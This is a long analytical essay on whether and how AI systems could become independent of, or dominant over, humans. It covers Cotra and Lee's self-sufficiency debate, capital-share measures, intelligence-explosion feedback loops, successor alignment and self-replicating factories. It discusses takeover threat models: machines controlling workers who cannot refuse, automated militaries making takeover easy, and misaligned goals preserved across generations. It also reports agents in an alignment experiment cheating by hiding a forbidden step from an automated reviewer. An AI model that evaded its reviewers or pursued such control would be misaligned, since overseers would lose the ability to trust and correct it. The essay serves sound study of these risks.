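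Coal had been in the ground for hundreds of millions of years, however, and was useless to any animal that did not know how to burn it. *Our future in the Anthropocene biosphere* credits the expansion since the 1950s to fossil energy together with new technology, social organization and cultural evolution. This seems right for the recent growth in human effects, but culture and cooperation seem more important in explaining why humans, and not some other ape, were able to use coal at all. Any ranking of these four causes is partly a guess, because only one species has ever reached this position and nobody can change one factor while holding the others fixed.

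### What the explanations imply for machines

Good's argument suggests that a single machine far cleverer than any person might be enough to displace people, if individual intelligence matters most. If culture matters most, copying and sharing knowledge quickly matters more than having a single brilliant mind. A child takes about twenty years to learn a fraction of what the adults around it know. A company can copy a trained model and all the knowledge in its weights in far less time. Models also start with a large part of human culture, since developers train them on human writing. On Henrich's view, a large population of AI systems no cleverer than people could therefore improve faster than people do.

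There are two reasons for caution. What one instance of a model works out does not automatically reach the others, so someone has to store it where they can use it or train a new model on it. Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes, whereas human culture advances partly because people try different things and keep what works.

If cooperation explains human dominance, it matters whether AI systems from rival companies would work together or would each work more readily with people, and the speed of copying does not settle this. The energy explanation rests on a different comparison. People before coal were as clever as people today but had a much smaller effect on the planet, which is a reason to doubt that clever machines could do much on their own while others controlled their power supply.

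### Dependence on other life

Humans became dominant while still depending on the rest of nature. They need plants for food and for much of their fuel and building material. Plants need soil, and some crops can supply their own nitrogen only with the help of bacteria in their roots. Land and sea have absorbed more than half of the greenhouse gases people have emitted over the past 150 years, according to PIK, and this has slowed warming considerably.

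Humans depend on some organisms more than others. Without plants, nearly everyone would starve. About three-quarters of the leading food crops do better when animals pollinate them, but wheat, rice and maize do not need pollinators, so losing every bee would make diets much poorer without ending farming. Gut bacteria break down fiber and make some vitamins, but laboratory mice raised without microbes can live on a suitable diet.

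A dominant species can also damage what it depends on, as people are doing. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* reports that the loss of wild animals has left ecosystems in many places less able to sustain food production and fresh water. PIK's *60 percent of the world’s land area is in a precarious state* (2025) estimates that ecosystems on 60 per cent of land have changed beyond locally safe limits, up from 37 per cent in 1900.

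Depending on plants and animals for food does not stop humans from dominating them, because crops and livestock cannot bargain by withholding that food. Machines might likewise dominate people while still needing them, but their position would be less secure, because the people who make the chips and run the power stations could see what was happening and refuse to keep working.

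## What it means for machines not to need people

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a test for whether AI systems form a *self-sufficient AI population*. They pass if, with their chips, robots, factories and power plants, they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly dropped dead. By "indefinitely" she means until they reach hard physical limits, such as the number of machines the Earth can support. She explained in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she wanted a more concrete milestone than "artificial general intelligence", a term some people already apply to current models.

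The systems can pass without becoming more intelligent. Cotra expects that they would quickly train better successors, but she left this out of the definition to keep the threshold low.

### What would stop today's machines

Today's AI systems would fail the test. Cotra gives no timetable, but what each part depends on determines roughly the order in which the parts would break down.

Electricity would probably fail first without people to fuel, balance and repair the grids that supply data centers. Backup generators would help only until their fuel ran out. Cooling would stop when the power did, or earlier if a pump failed, and closely packed processors have to shut down within minutes without it. Newer data centers depend on more elaborate cooling than older ones. The investment data firm MSCI (2026) reports that nearly all new capacity in 2017 followed conventional designs, mostly with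 air cooling, whereas most construction starts are now either AI-ready or equipped for direct liquid cooling.

If power and cooling lasted, the next problem would be repair. Disks, switches and processors would fail one at a time, and each failure would be permanent without a technician or robot to fit a replacement. Even with a robot, the spare parts in the building would eventually run out. The population would then shrink over some years as its hardware wore out.

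The lack of new chips would matter last, but it would be the hardest problem to solve. Machines would have to run the whole supply chain, from the quartz mine to the data center. In his debate with Cotra, Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving their equipment and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Today's AI systems would have far fewer working hands for the job.

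*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) tried to estimate how long it would take to develop the technologies that machines would need to survive without people. With ChatGPT's help, Yamakawa listed 21 of them, including self-repair, spare parts, energy supply and the upkeep of chip factories. Five language models then rated the difficulty of each, assuming different amounts of human help. Yamakawa concludes that full self-sufficiency could take more than a century at 2024 levels of technology, and much less if people helped.

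This is weak evidence about dates. The ratings reflect what the models of 2024 had learned from human writing, and AI has advanced a great deal since. The list also includes judging what is ethical by human society's standards, which machines would hardly need if every human were dead. The evidence is more useful as a reminder that a population with plenty of power could still fail because it lacked a replacement valve.

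### Capability, deployment and human hands

AI systems could have the skills to pass Cotra's test and still fail it for lack of robots. Suppose that they could run every power station through robots, but the power companies had kept their human crews and bought few robots. If the crews died, the systems would have almost no means of maintaining the grid, although Cotra allows that they might find some creative solution. Software that can do a job spreads much faster than the machines needed to do it. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) points out that companies cannot copy robots as they copy software, because robots are physical objects.

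Cotra regards this dependence on deployment as an advantage of the test. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can, because it would be faster and cheaper. In Planned Obsolescence she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once automation was possible. The industry likes new technology and faces fewer rules than consumer businesses do, and AI companies could take over the work of slow suppliers themselves. Her argument seems more convincing for chip designers than for electricity grids, which governments regulate closely and AI companies mostly do not own.

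Machines might also stop needing human judgment before they stop needing human physical labor. Cotra and Lee discussed a society in which an AI system makes all the important decisions, and people wear cameras and earpieces so that it can tell them exactly what to do. Lee thought this might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. These machines would fail the test of surviving without people, because their human workers would die with everyone else. But they would depend on people much less than today's systems do, since anyone able to follow instructions could replace an expert in chip-making.

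Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people this would take. Cotra suggested that thousands might be enough to work alongside millions of robots. Lee first said tens of millions, and later said he did not know whether it was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain the AI population today. She wants someone to map the whole supply chain, count the people it needs, and track how that number falls.

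### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Machines will probably stop needing people gradually, and at different times in different industries. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra named three stages. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines alone can produce something, however little. It reaches *parity* when removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people would, and *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output.

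Farming has not reached even the first stage. If nobody could do farm work, tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle and people would starve, as they would have in the year 1000. Cotra estimates that without machines, modern yields would fall by well over 90 per cent. The loss from removing people and the loss from removing machines add up to more than 100 per cent because each makes the other more productive.

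Suppose, using invented figures, that a region harvests 100 tonnes of grain when people and machines work together, 8 tonnes when people work alone, and nothing when machines work alone. Farming there becomes adequate once machines alone can harvest a single tonne, reaches parity when they can harvest more than 8 tonnes, and reaches supremacy when they can harvest more than 100. At parity, the region could still lose about nine-tenths of its harvest if the people left. In a sector that already relies on machines, parity shows only that people would produce less alone than machines would, although the word suggests that people have become dispensable.

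Cotra uses chess as an example of supremacy. A person teamed with a computer can still draw against another computer, but only by deferring to their computer partner on every move. Anyone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would leave the person out.

Machines could reach supremacy in farming while still relying on tractors that people build, so success in one sector does not make them self-sufficient. To be self-sufficient, they would need to handle what Cotra calls AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, the factories that make equipment for them, power plants and everything else that goes into making and running AI systems. Even adequacy in AI production might not be enough. Machines that could make a few chips a year without people would count as adequate, but their population would shrink if old chips wore out faster than the machines could replace them.

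AI research, the work of developing better models, is likely to reach each stage sooner because much more of it takes place on computers. When Cotra wrote the post, she thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy. She expected that if agents had to replace all the human researchers, they would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she was not sure, because tens of thousands of agents might still advance the field a little over several years. Agents have also improved since then. The moment of adequacy would be hard to notice, because no company would hand over its research to machines that could barely do it.

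Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. AI production would follow once companies had installed AI in enough places and built enough robots. If she is right about the order, AI systems could for a time design their own successors but still depend on people to make the chips.

### The debate between Cotra and Lee

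In their 2026 debate, Cotra and Lee disagreed about how soon machines would become self-sufficient. Cotra thought it more likely than not to happen within ten years, and had written in January that it might happen within five. Lee gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

Lee's doubts come partly from reporting on robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years earlier he had gone to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carry lunches at four miles an hour. He wrote at the time that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 per cent of cases ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long the rest would take. Lee thinks that even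 after someone builds a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person, manufacturers would need another ten to twenty years to make 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

These cases are better evidence about some parts of the supply chain than about others. Lee himself says that delivering lunch was not very profitable. Automating a chip factory would be far more profitable, because AI companies already want more chips than manufacturers can make. But automating a quartz mine or the repair of telephone cables may be no more profitable than delivering lunch, and a self-sufficient population would need the mine and probably the cables.

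Lee also thinks today's humanoid robots' hands are inadequate. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it, which is much harder for a robot than dancing. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, attributed to the roboticist Rodney Brooks the argument that engineers do not yet have the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so robots have no such data to learn from. She also gave the usual reply that robots could make do with other sensors, as self-driving cars add radar to their cameras.

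Cotra thinks the larger obstacle is the software that controls the robots. If she is right, better AI would make the robots that factories already produce much more useful, and extrapolating from their growing numbers would make sense. If Lee is right, those robots are prototypes and the growth that matters has not begun. Neither had a measurement that could settle this, and Cotra said she would want to see a graph of how robotic hands were improving.

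Lee worries as much about the cost of repairing robots as about their hands. A human body can work for ten to thirty years and heal its own cuts, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and break down after a few days. If a machine population needed only a thousand bodies, it could keep going by constantly replacing them, but this would not work if it needed many millions.

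The dates also depend on how many robots are needed. Cotra spoke of millions, and asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if production were doubling every year. At that rate, starting from 10,000 robots in the first year, manufacturers would need nine years to build five million, fourteen to build 100 million and seventeen to build a billion, even if none ever broke. A forecast of ten years therefore holds only if millions of robots are enough, production grows much faster, or other kinds of machine do much of the work.

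Lee used the example of the vanished semiconductor workers to illustrate *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people have and textbooks leave out. Thousands of people in Taiwan, he said, know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong otherwise. Cotra answered that companies would already have trained AI systems on this knowledge because doing so would be profitable, and that more intelligent systems could recover what was missing by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and learning from their mistakes. Lee doubted that the profits would be so large, since he expected that chip factories had already automated most routine tasks and kept people mainly to fix machines. The AI systems would also have to relearn the work before their existing chips wore out.

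Lee's main argument is that partly automated work may be so productive that companies have little reason to automate the rest. He expects them to automate 95 to 99 per cent of each job with specialized machines, such as arms bolted to a factory floor, and to hire a person to carry parts and repair the arms. The economists Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that limit a process's output "weak links". In their model of automation, people, who improve slowly, continue to limit output even when rapidly improving machines do most of the tasks. The consequences for Cotra's test are more severe, because without those people output could fall to zero.

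If automation removed 99 per cent of the work from each of 30 million jobs, 300,000 people could in principle do what was left. Lee points out that they could not easily divide it among themselves, because somebody has to be in Chile to work at a mine there. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most of these leftover tasks at around the same time, much as language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time after companies trained them on a very wide range of text. It is still uncertain whether physical work will follow the same pattern, partly because companies have no stock of recorded physical work comparable to the enormous stock of text they started with for language models.

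Machines might also become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra suggested that very intelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agreed that enough intelligent AI would probably find a way, but thought it might take decades. As a comparison, he said that engineers can build airplanes but have no idea how to build something that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Trends in robot manufacturing provide little evidence about this route, so even good data on robots would not completely reconcile the two forecasts.

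Cotra and Lee each said what would change their mind about when machines will become self-sufficient. Cotra would expect it later if general-purpose robotics stagnated, or if machines did not take over more of the work in chip factories and power plants during the next few years. Lee would expect it sooner if manufacturers began producing cheap, reliable humanoids in fast-growing numbers. Even clumsy ones would count, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but few of the robots were humanoid, he would see this as a sign that people still had an essential role. Cotra would care only whether automation was spreading through the supply chain, so a boom in specialized factory robots could leave each of them more confident in their own view.

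### The network-adjusted capital share

Nobody has yet counted the indispensable people, as Cotra wants, but economic accounts offer an indirect measure of *closure*. Closure is the share of the parts, materials, energy and know-how a productive system needs that it makes for itself. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) includes one such measure, the *network-adjusted capital share* of a good. This is the share of each dollar spent on the good that goes to capital (machines, buildings, software and other property) rather than labor, counted across the whole supply chain.

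Phil Trammell, an economist who works on the measure, explained it to the research organization Epoch AI with a five-dollar cup of coffee. Setting taxes aside, suppose that one dollar pays the café's staff, one goes to its owners, and three buy beans, cups and electricity. The café's accounts treat the three dollars as a single expense, but part of that money pays the people who grow the beans. The bean farm also buys a tractor, and part of the tractor's price pays the people who built it. Nobody could trace every payment by hand, but the US government publishes tables of what each industry buys from the others, and with these an economist can solve for all the industries at once:

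sᵢ = kᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼsⱼ

Here sᵢ is the network-adjusted capital share of industry i, kᵢ is the fraction of its revenue that goes directly to the owners of capital, and aᵢⱼ is the fraction it spends on inputs from industry j. If every supplier divided its revenue as the café does, each kᵢ would be 0.2 and each industry's aᵢⱼ would sum to 0.6, so s = 0.2 + 0.6s, and the share would be 50 per cent.

A share of 100 per cent would mean that no payment anywhere in the chain went to labor. Trammell takes this to mean that the good would still be produced if everyone on Earth died. The Lab calls this a full self-replication loop.

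The actual figures are far from that. Trammell told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026 that the share for American computer and electronic products was very stable at around 50 per cent. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported in its 1 July 2026 update that the share for electronics was flat or slightly falling, and that the highest share in any sector was flat and below its peak earlier this century.

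Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks twelve signs of an AI-driven transformation of the economy. As of May, it found no evidence of transformation in seven, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two. By the July update, the counts were six, four and two. One of the two indicators with strong evidence is the ordinary capital share, the part of all income that goes to owners of capital. Fortune (2026) reported that labor's share in the United States had fallen to 52.8 per cent, the lowest since records began in 1947. But the economist Gregory Daco told the magazine that the productivity gains behind this largely predate the AI boom. Owners can receive more of a country's income because their firms have become more profitable, whether or not those firms need fewer people.

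The network-adjusted share has the same weakness, since it measures payments, which are only indirect evidence of who is indispensable. A monopoly could push up the share by raising its prices, without automating anything. A chain with a share of 99.9 per cent might still stop if one badly paid technician died. The share could also stay below 100 per cent even if machines could do everything, because customers preferred some human service or the law required it. Trammell adds that the separate figures for semiconductors appear only every five years, and that American data may miss automation in countries such as Japan. Still, the share would probably have risen by now if machines were replacing people throughout the electronics supply chain. It has stayed flat, which is some evidence that they are not.

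### Independence and dominance

Even a share of 100 per cent would not settle who was in charge. The money that once went to workers would go to the machines' owners, who under present law are people. Cotra's test is about what machines could do if people were gone, so it does not measure dominance by control, which depends on what machines can do when people are there to object.

Many living things can survive without people but have no control over them. Wild crows would survive if every human died, yet they have no say in how people use land. A fully automated chain of mines, factories and data centers might likewise be able to run for centuries without people, even though its owners could still shut it down or a government could bomb it. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell grants that people could intervene against self-replicating machines, but such machines would worry him more than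 ordinary ones because they would carry on unless somebody acted.

Machines could also rule people while depending on their work, as a master depends on his slaves. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still needing people for important physical tasks. The society of cameras and earpieces would be an example if the workers could not refuse. Lee hoped the workers would not put up with it.

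Whether people could refuse to work for the machines depends largely on how many workers the machines need and how easily they could replace them. If an AI population depends on tens of millions of people, many with rare skills, a strike in a few trades could stop it. If it needs only a few thousand people who can follow instructions, it might be able to recruit or coerce enough of them. Yamakawa suggests that humanity might deliberately delay the machines' self-sufficiency to keep this bargaining power, but also warns that doing so could entrench a conflict if the AI systems were meant to preserve themselves.

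Self-sufficient machines would make an existing ruler more secure, even a human one. Trammell suggests that dictatorships might become more stable if a dictator no longer needed the population's support to produce the equipment for suppressing it. Cotra argues that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would destroy themselves too. Dependence on people might therefore deter a system that wanted to survive and understood its own supply chain, but it would not protect people from one that miscalculated or did not care whether it survived.

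Cotra argues in her post on the three stages, in Planned Obsolescence, that once machines reached supremacy in AI production, it would be trivial for them to take over the world if they wanted to. She reasons that people would by then be worse than useless in any physical contest, so every country would rely on an entirely automated military. This conclusion requires more than self-sufficiency. Governments would have to give the machines control of their weapons, and either the machines of rival countries would have to cooperate or one country's would have to defeat the rest.

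## Machines that design their successors

AI systems may be able to design their own successors well before they can do without human miners and chip-makers. I. J. Good expected the ability to design successors to cause an intelligence explosion on its own. He treated design as a single activity, but AI can improve through better software, better chips or more chips, and these advance at very different speeds.

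### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes a feedback loop for each source of improvement. In the *software loop*, AI systems improve the training methods, data and other software that go into the next systems, which then do the same work better. In the *chip technology loop*, AI systems take over the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and ASML, which makes equipment for chip factories. Better chips allow more capable systems, which design still better chips. In the *chip production loop*, AI systems and robots also do the physical work, from mining raw materials to running factories, and use the extra chips to design better robots and build more factories.

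Each loop has a built-in delay. Training a leading model takes about three months, although developers can adjust a finished one much faster. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but at recent rates of growth, factories need about a year to make as many chips as already exist. A new chip factory takes years to build. Davidson and colleagues therefore think it very unlikely that machines would go from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days, as in the "fast takeoff" that Bostrom described.

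A loop can also be too weak to speed up, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), by the same three writers, expresses this as a number, r, which is how many times output doubles when the total work put in so far doubles. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, but if r is below 1, each takes longer and the loop gradually fades.

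Suppose 200 units of past research have produced an AI system that does 20 units of useful work a month, 2 of which go into further research. The stock of research then grows by 1 per cent a month. When the stock reaches 400, the system must do 40 units of work a month to keep up that rate. With an r of 1.2, meaning that output doubles 1.2 times for each doubling of research, it does 46 units and growth rises to 1.15 per cent. With an r of 0.8 it does about 35, and growth falls to 0.87 per cent. If the first doubling of research took a year, ten doublings would take about six years with an r of 1.2, ten years with an r of 1, and twenty years with an r of 0.8.

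Human population growth sped up in this way for most of history. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. Davidson and colleagues explain that more people could farm more land and come up with more ideas about how to farm it. Growth has since slowed, mainly because people have chosen to have fewer children, so a feedback loop can weaken long before it reaches a physical limit.

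The table gives Davidson and colleagues' estimates for each loop. The last column shows the possible gain in effective computing power, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware.

| Loop | Main delay | r | Chance of speeding up by itself | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months | About 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months | Comfortably above 1 | 65% | About a millionfold |
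| Chip production | Years | Above 1 | 80% | About 100,000-fold on Earth |

The evidence on software comes from a few narrow fields. Past gains in efficiency imply an r of about 1.4 for image recognition and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of planning, but only 0.8 for computer chess. The overall range runs from a loop that fades quickly to one that explodes, so the estimate of 50 per cent reflects little more than uncertainty. The estimate for chip production has a firmer basis, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots unless raw materials become much harder to extract. But this loop starts last, because it requires machines that can already build their own bodies. All the estimates would be lower if they accounted for regulation, war and other human obstacles.

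### How much AI research machines do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the AI company's family of models, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to its codebase as of May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this overstates the real gain. By August, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from 1 per cent in March, and about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of this work.

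OpenAI's agents are improving quickly but unevenly. In October they completed, without human help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) puts their success rate at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. The company also reports that its agents run for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in research. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this measures how long the agents run, not what they discover.

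*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that gives more direct evidence of what machines can do to other machines. An AI system is *aligned* if it does what benefits the people it serves. The experiment covered ten measurable failures of alignment, such as deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs. Five Claude agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small open model with it, and saw the score. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

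The agents' methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed anything. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Perhaps more surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from a human idea. But people had chosen the failures and the tests, and Chen and colleagues had to exclude 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs for cheating, including some in which the agent had hidden a forbidden step from the automated reviewer.

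Models are worse at deciding which research is worth doing than at carrying it out. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview code for training a small model and asked for a faster version. The result ran about 52 times faster, whereas a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. But the company reports that Claude still falls well short at choosing goals, and that it is unclear whether today's training methods could close the gap. Anthropic doubts that this would slow progress much, because most advances in AI come from small steps rather than rare new ideas.

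Anthropic got a more encouraging result on smaller decisions. It asked models what they would do next at 129 moments when a researcher was about to go off course. Its best model in April 2026 beat the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for its best model in November 2025. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. So models can often spot a mistake, but it would be risky to let them overrule a good researcher.

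The evidence is thinnest on whether improved systems are better at making further improvements, which a feedback loop requires. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese overview of self-improving AI, describes a system called AIDE² that ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improved versions. The later versions also did better on unfamiliar tasks, but nobody has shown that they were better at improving another version. The overview adds that people still set such systems' goals and control the tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, also reports that people set the research priorities at AI companies and judge which results to pursue.

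### What a successor inherits

Human parents pass on genes without choosing which ones, and then have some influence on the child's mind through upbringing. The child still has the same kind of brain as its parents and much the same needs, and it usually learns their language. A machine's designers can choose far more about it, but they have no guarantee that it will resemble them.

A *lineage* is a line of AI models in which later ones are copied, trained or designed from earlier ones. What a successor inherits depends on how it was made. If a developer copies a model's weights and trains them further, the successor starts with nearly everything the earlier model had learned. If the developer trains a new model on text that an older one wrote, the new model may pick up some of the older one's tendencies. But if a model only writes the training program for a successor with a different structure,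 the two may have little in common.

One model can also influence another more as a teacher than as a parent. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, that version came close to the released Opus 4.8 on the ten failures, though this provides little evidence about its alignment in other respects. A model can have several such teachers, including some from rival companies, so a diagram of descent among models would look more like a web than a family tree.

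### Which machine would be dominant

Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic expects each version of Claude might eventually build the next without human involvement. Suppose this happens, and each version controls the world's electricity for six months before handing it over to its successor. If people cannot take the electricity back, machines control them throughout, but it is not obvious which machine is dominant.

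Each model would be dominant by control during its six months if it could refuse to give up its position. If engineers could replace it whenever they liked, as they can with today's models, the engineers would be in control.

A lineage of machines could be dominant for longer than any of its members, as a royal dynasty can outlast each of its monarchs. Calling the lineage dominant makes most sense if each model passes its goals to the next, because someone could then predict what the lineage would do without knowing which model was in charge. If the goals changed with each version, the lineage would only be a series of rulers, each built by the one before. Each might treat people quite differently, but people would have no more say under one than under another.

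A product line is a weaker candidate because its models may share only a name. Anthropic could train a model that owed nothing to earlier ones and still call it Claude. If a product line seemed dominant, the company that owned it would probably hold the real power. Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to favor whoever owns the most AI chips and the best algorithms, possibly a single company. They expect power to spread more widely if an explosion needs all three loops, because mines, factories and power plants belong to many owners in many countries. In either case, a group of people might be the first to become dominant through self-designing machines.

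Machines as a class could be dominant by abundance or effect without cooperating, since their numbers and effects add up either way. Control does not add up so simply, because rival lineages might divide the world's chips and power plants among themselves, with none able to overrule the rest. If people had no say over any of it, machines would still dominate them, much as feudal lords dominated peasants while fighting each other. It could then be clear that people had lost control even if it was unclear which machine had gained it. But if people could play one lineage off against another, they would keep some leverage.

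### Whether a machine would trust its successor

Good hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile enough to tell people how to control it. That machine might face the same problem with the machine it was designing. If it had a goal of its own, a more capable successor with a different goal could prevent it from achieving that goal. It would then have a reason to wait to build the successor until it could check what the successor would do. Anthropic allows that models might be wise enough to halt development if they could not solve this problem.

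Checking a successor would be hard for a machine for much the same reasons it is hard for people. Chen and colleagues found that when agents optimized for a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so a successor could pass its maker's test and still behave badly elsewhere. Anthropic also says that people are still better than models at deciding which results to trust, and a machine with that weakness would judge the evidence about its successor poorly.

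Small errors could build up over many generations. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each model has a 99 per cent chance of passing on its goals intact, and that nothing repairs a failure. After fifty generations, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that the original goals had survived. At three months a generation, that would take twelve and a half years. Anthropic similarly worries that the rare misbehavior of today's models could become more common and harder to understand as models build their successors.

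People have children without being able to check the children's goals in advance, but they have reasons that a machine lacks. Parents grow old and die, and their children depend on them for years and usually turn out recognizably like them. A model does not age, and its weights can last as long as someone keeps copying them, so it does not need a successor to survive.

A machine might build a successor anyway. It might have no goal beyond its current task and train its replacement because someone asked it to. Or it might consider a rival lineage more dangerous than its own successor. Anthropic describes a similar pressure on companies, which may be reluctant to slow down if that would let the least cautious developers catch up. A machine might also overestimate how well it understood its successor.

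A cautious machine could still be dangerous to people. If its goals conflicted with theirs, its skill at checking successors would help it preserve those goals for generations. A machine that distrusted new designs could also keep its own and expand by running more copies of itself. Davidson and colleagues note that more computing power makes AI more capable even when the software stays the same, partly because more copies can run at once. But this expansion would require many more chips and much more electricity, which people supply for now.

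## Machines that build their own bodies and supply their own energy

To do without people, machines would have to make everything needed to build more machines, from chips and robot bodies to power plants. Mathematicians and engineers asked whether this was possible long before any robot could try it.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would have to contain to build a copy of itself. There seemed to be a logical obstacle. A machine that builds from plans would need a plan of itself to make a copy. But the plan is part of the machine, so the plan would have to include a plan of itself, and so on without end.

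Von Neumann avoided this problem with a machine in four parts. A *constructor* builds any machine from a coded description of it. A *copier* duplicates a description without acting on it. A *controller* switches the constructor and copier on and off in the right order. The *description* covers the other three parts but not itself.

To reproduce, the controller first has the constructor follow the description to build a second constructor, copier and controller. It then has the copier duplicate the description and puts the duplicate into the new machine, which can then reproduce in the same way. This avoids the regress because the machine uses the description first as instructions and then as an object to copy. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in both ways, following genes to make proteins and copying the DNA before they divide.

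The offspring can also be more complicated than the parent. If someone adds a plan for an extra device to the description, the next machine will have the device and pass it on to its own offspring.

In 1863 Butler could not decide whether machines would ever have reproductive organs of their own. Von Neumann's design showed that self-reproducing machines are logically possible, but it leaves out most of the engineering. In his first version, the machine floats among ready-made parts, such as girders and switches, and picks out what it needs. The later version, which Arthur Burks completed after von Neumann's death and published in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, runs on a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states, and needs no energy or raw materials. A real machine would have to make its parts from ore and find the energy to smelt it.

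### A factory on the Moon

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a NASA study team that worked in the summer of 1980, describes a factory that would reproduce on the Moon from a "seed" of about 100 tonnes. Mobile robots would dig up lunar soil, and a chemical plant would separate it into useful elements. Workshops would turn these into parts for other robots to assemble. Solar cells would supply the power. If every factory made one copy a year, a single seed would become about a thousand factories in ten years.

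Much of the study concerns closure, the share of its own needs that such a system can meet. Closure of parts requires the factory to make every component it contains, down to the bearings. Closure of materials requires it to get the right elements from its surroundings. Carbon and hydrogen are hard to get on the Moon because lunar soil contains so little of them. Closure of energy requires enough power for every process, including making new solar cells. Closure of information requires the system to hold all its instructions, as von Neumann's machine does, and to detect and correct errors without outside help. The factory must also make its parts faster than they wear out.

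The last few per cent of closure are the hardest. Most of a factory's weight is in frames, pipes, cables and casings, which fairly simple machines can make. Microchips, sensors and precision bearings weigh little, but making them takes very pure materials and some of the most complicated equipment ever built. A machine that engineers add to make one missing part may contain several others that the system cannot make. The NASA team accepted that a lunar factory would import such parts from Earth, at least at first.

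If self-copying factories must import even a few per cent of their mass, their growth can change from exponential to linear. Suppose, with invented figures, that a 100-tonne factory can make 96 tonnes of each copy and needs the other four from Earth, which can send 40 tonnes a year. The number of factories doubles every year until there are sixteen. After that, they can add only ten a year, however many there already are, because 40 tonnes of imports are enough for only ten copies. Whoever ships the imports could also stop the growth by withholding them.

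A large set of factories could more plausibly reproduce collectively than a single machine could reproduce alone, as von Neumann's does. Each factory would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, points out that individual robots probably won't be able to copy themselves. A robot in this network would be like a worker ant, which has no offspring although its colony reproduces. Today the smallest industrial network that could reproduce itself probably includes a large part of the world's industry, along with the people who work in it.

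### A simple growth calculation

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast such a network could grow by comparing what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022 American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, or about 48 cents a year for each dollar of capital.

Suppose that all of this yield goes into new capital, and that the new capital is as productive as the old. If K is the stock of capital and t is time in years, then:

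dK/dt = 0.48K, so K = K₀e^(0.48t)

The stock has doubled when e^(0.48t) = 2, which takes ln 2 / 0.48, or about 1.4 years. Forethought gives "about two years" for the same figures, which is 5.4 divided by 2.6. That would be right if the new machines stood idle until the old ones had doubled the stock. The time is 1.4 years if the new machines start work at once and help build the rest.

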